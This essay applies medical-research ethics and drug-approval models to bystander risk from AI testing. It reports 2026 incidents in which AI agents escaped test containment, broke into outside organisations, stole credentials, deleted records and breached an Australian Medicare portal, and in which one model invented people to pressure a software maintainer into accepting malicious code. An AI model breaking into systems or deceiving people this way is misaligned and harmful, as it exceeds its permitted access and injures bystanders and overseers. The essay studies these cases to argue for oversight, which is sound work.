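American federal research regulations mention only the duty to minimise risks to research subjects, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, so some writers doubt that ethics committees should consider risks to anyone else. Others reply that the ordinary duty not to harm people also covers those outside a study. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* adds that the rules set no specific limit on risks to non-participants and do not require their consent. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch has pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders.

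In digital research, a participant's phone or camera may record people nearby. These people do not meet the definition of a human subject, so an ethics committee may never consider their rights. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* describes a participant who worried that location tracking could create legal trouble for an undocumented person travelling with someone in the study. An AI assistant that reads its user's inbox raises the same problem for everyone who has written to that user.

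Writers on bystander risk have proposed four kinds of protection, which can be combined.

One safeguard for people exposed without their consent is a ceiling on the risk. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, observe that regulations around the world set no limit on the risks that consenting adults may accept, although most ethics committees refuse some studies as too dangerous. If a risk can be too high for people who agreed to it, the ceiling should be much lower for people who did not. It cannot be zero, since even driving volunteers to a clinic endangers pedestrians. A reasonable ceiling is the risk that strangers already impose on one another in daily life, with exceptions only for research of great public value.

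Notification is easier, but it helps only people who can act on it. A nurse who knows that a patient has a pig's kidney can take extra care with blood samples. A patient whose records sit on a government server can't act on a warning that an AI system might one day break in, though the agency that runs the server can do a lot if it is told promptly about an actual break-in.

Many people think it fair for whoever profits from a risky activity to compensate its victims, even if nobody was careless, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to take care. But compensation comes after the harm, so it cannot make leaked medical records private again, and victims cannot claim it if they never learn that an AI system was responsible.

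The most demanding proposal is to ask the community. In 2016, officials held a non-binding vote on a planned release of genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. The county as a whole voted in favour, but the neighbourhood chosen for the first release voted against, and the company eventually released the mosquitoes elsewhere in the Keys. The community's answer depended on where officials drew its boundary. An AI agent with internet access could affect people anywhere, so nobody can draw such a boundary.

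### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems under test repeatedly broke into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

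Anthropic found the three cases on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In one case the model got into a database of real user data. In another, malicious software was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model used that company's login details to get further into its systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

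The Australian case is the best documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not write to the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first looked at it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

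OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on public products (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the delay as well as the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). A week later, its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

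The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government safety body, also exposed bystanders. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to test their full capabilities. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do.

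| Who ran the test | Whom the model reached | When (2026) | When they were told | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unnamed third parties | January | After Anthropic found the case in August | Break-ins |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | From 27 July | Stolen login details and user data, deleted records |
| OpenAI, according to Information Age | Services Australia | 19 June | 10 September | Access to non-public data and internal files |
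| AISI | Software maintainers and other people online | 25–28 July | Around the time of AISI's report on 4 August | None found |

Meta made a similar admission in August, according to DHInsights, about a model that got into another company's systems while Meta was testing it. OpenAI published six incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical" but took months to find and disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

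None of the people in the table was a user. Nobody had chosen them either, although every proposal for who should go first assumes that somebody chooses. Anthropic's four incidents happened during its regular pre-release tests, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was still internal. A company's staff may be the first to use a new model, but the first person it puts at risk can be a stranger who maintains free software or a civil servant in Canberra.

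The known harm was modest and no report describes an injury, but that is only partly reassuring. The organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, so without its search no harm to bystanders would have been recorded. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The risk also remains. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though simulated results may not carry over to real systems.

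The delays came from slow discovery and slow reporting. Anthropic was slow to discover the break-ins but told the victims within three days of doing so. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach and then at least another four weeks to report it. Better monitoring would speed up discovery, but faster reporting needs only a deadline. European data protection law is one model, as it generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data.

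### Who can stop a trial

Three kinds of outsider can help protect the people a medical study might harm. An ethics committee reviews the plan before anyone takes part. In many large trials, an independent safety board of doctors and statisticians then reviews the results as they come in, including some that the researchers may not see. The trial's sponsor usually makes the final decision, but would find it very hard to defend ignoring the board's advice. In 2002, an American study of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women ended about three years early after its board recommended stopping because breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance. Finally, a regulator can refuse to let a trial start or order it to stop.

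Small first trials often rely on an internal safety group instead of an independent board. Neither was designed mainly to protect bystanders, but each has at least some power over a researcher who wants to continue.

Only medical AI has a counterpart to ethics committees. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports what 14 experts said when asked how the seven requirements of Emanuel and colleagues should apply to a trial of software that checks photographs of young people's eyes for diabetic disease. The panel wanted researchers to check for bias beforehand, compare the software with existing care, and make sure that patients could get treatment after a positive result. By contrast, no comparable panel had to approve an exercise in which a general model with its safeguards off could reach the open internet.

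A committee would also have to ask about bystanders early. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which kinds of impact a developer looks for and which groups it consults. They report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer that plans only for its users probably won't discover harm to other people until one of them complains.

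The nearest thing to a safety board is an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for eight weeks, with a possible extension. METR can read records from before and after the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it. This access is generous, but the investigation began after the harm and depends on an agreement with the company under investigation, and METR has no power to halt a test. AISI was in the researcher's position, because it was running the experiment in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models misbehaved. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and sensibly planned to have METR review its conduct too.

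Developers therefore still decide for themselves whether a test is safe to run, how serious an incident was, and when to tell the victims, which are the questions that matter most to bystanders. Anthropic's two reports illustrate the problem. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored strong evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It also reported that one model had deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a company's first assessment is the one most people read, and Anthropic's was too lenient on its own model.

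Congress may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

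Approval before release would have come too late for Services Australia, because the model that broke into its portal was not being considered for release. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the breach sooner, and liability to third parties would give the company a reason to look for breaches. For bystanders, those two measures are more useful than approval before release.

### Van de Poel's conditions for experiments on society

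In 1979 the Belmont Report left "social experimentation" to others. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, addressed it in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He argued that nobody can reliably predict what a new technology will do to society, so introducing one is an experiment, and society should judge it as one. He derived 16 conditions for doing so from four principles of medical ethics.

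| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way exists to learn about the risks and benefits. Someone monitors data and risks while respecting privacy. The organisers can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to. They contain risks as far as is reasonable. They scale up deliberately. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society in. The experiment does not undermine resilience. |
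| Doing good | Social benefits are reasonable to expect. It is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. |
| Respect for autonomy | The people affected know about it. Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it. The people affected can influence it. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible or, failing that, victims get compensation. |

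Of Van de Poel's conditions, those on autonomy depart furthest from medicine. Individual consent cannot work for a technology that affects everyone in a city, because one objector could stop it or, more likely, nobody would be asked. He instead requires that people be informed and have influence, and that approval be collective, which suits bystanders much better.

The 2026 tests meet some of the conditions. Society benefits from knowing what a model can do before criminals have it, and AISI stopped quickly once it knew of the problem. But Anthropic failed to contain its tests, and months passed before anyone noticed. The people affected did not know about the experiment, had no say in it and could not withdraw. It is also doubtful that the tests meet the first condition, because testers could have learned a great deal using a sealed network. AISI now plans to make its staff justify internet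 access each time instead of granting it by default.

The framework has weaknesses. A company could declare that it had contained the risks "as far as is reasonable", so someone else has to check. Democratic approval can also expose a minority to a risk that the majority accepted, as might have happened to the neighbourhood in Florida. Australians have no vote in the country where OpenAI trains its models. For tests that can reach across borders, strict containment is the most realistic substitute for a vote, because people who are never exposed do not need one.

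### Should AI need approval, as drugs do?

In 1937 an American company killed more than 100 people by selling an antibiotic dissolved in a toxic liquid. The law did not require the company to test the product first. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drugs worked too. Supporters of a similar system for AI argue that it would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the model and gains most from releasing it. Approval would also spare bystanders from having to discover the harm, trace it to a model and sue.

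Critics reply that the FDA can rely on trials that measure a drug's effects fairly well, while AI tests are still poor. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. A regulator with the same tests would have approved the model, and the approval might have made everyone less careful. This danger is real, but drug testing was also crude in 1938, and it improved partly because companies could not sell drugs without it. Until AI tests improve, a regulator could approve models for limited uses and treat a good result as weak evidence of safety.

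Another objection is that an AI model is not a fixed product. Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that FDA-style approval fits frontier AI badly if regulators apply it simplistically. The product is hard to define, several companies may share responsibility for one system, nobody can put a probability on some of the harms, and risks can spread from one person to another. These difficulties are more a reason to design approval differently than to reject it. The FDA has already authorised more than 1,000 AI medical devices, according to Nichol and colleagues, and it can approve planned changes to a device in advance. A general model is much harder to define than a device such as an eye test, so a regulator would do better to approve particular powers, such as acting online without supervision, than the model as a whole.

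Delay is the most common complaint. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary application in about ten months, after years of trials, and by then most AI models are out of date. In the meantime, people go without a better model, as patients go without a good drug when its approval is late. Supporters of review can answer that only the most dangerous models need it and that the law can set a short deadline. This answer works if the regulator has enough skilled staff to meet the deadline. If it doesn't, it will either approve models without checking them properly or block them because it ran out of time.

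Critics also fear that requiring approval would protect large companies, which can afford the paperwork, and do nothing about models from abroad. The first fear is reasonable, since drug approval is expensive and favours firms that know the process. Requiring approval only for models with dangerous abilities would spare most small developers, though not one with a very capable model. The second problem applies to any national law, and such a law can also neglect bystanders abroad. The FDA protects people who take drugs in the United States, but an American AI regulator that considered only Americans would have had no reason to care about Services Australia.

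Dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides may be a better comparison for AI than drugs. Stix and colleagues looked at how governments regulate seven risky fields, including new drugs and medical devices, and judged these three to be closer to AI because their harms can spread fast, widely and irreversibly. A laboratory that works with a deadly virus has to contain it from the first day, long before anyone considers selling a vaccine.

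For bystanders, the most useful part of the drug system is therefore the permission to begin a trial rather than the permission to sell. An American company must send the FDA its plan before it first gives a new drug to people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. A similar rule could cover any test of a highly capable model with its safeguards off or with a route to the internet. The developer would state how it will contain the model, who will monitor the test, what would make it stop the test, and how soon it will tell anyone the model reaches. An agency could clear routine tests in batches so that the rule did not slow every experiment. The rule should also apply to government testers, because having a public institute in charge did not make the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive any safer.
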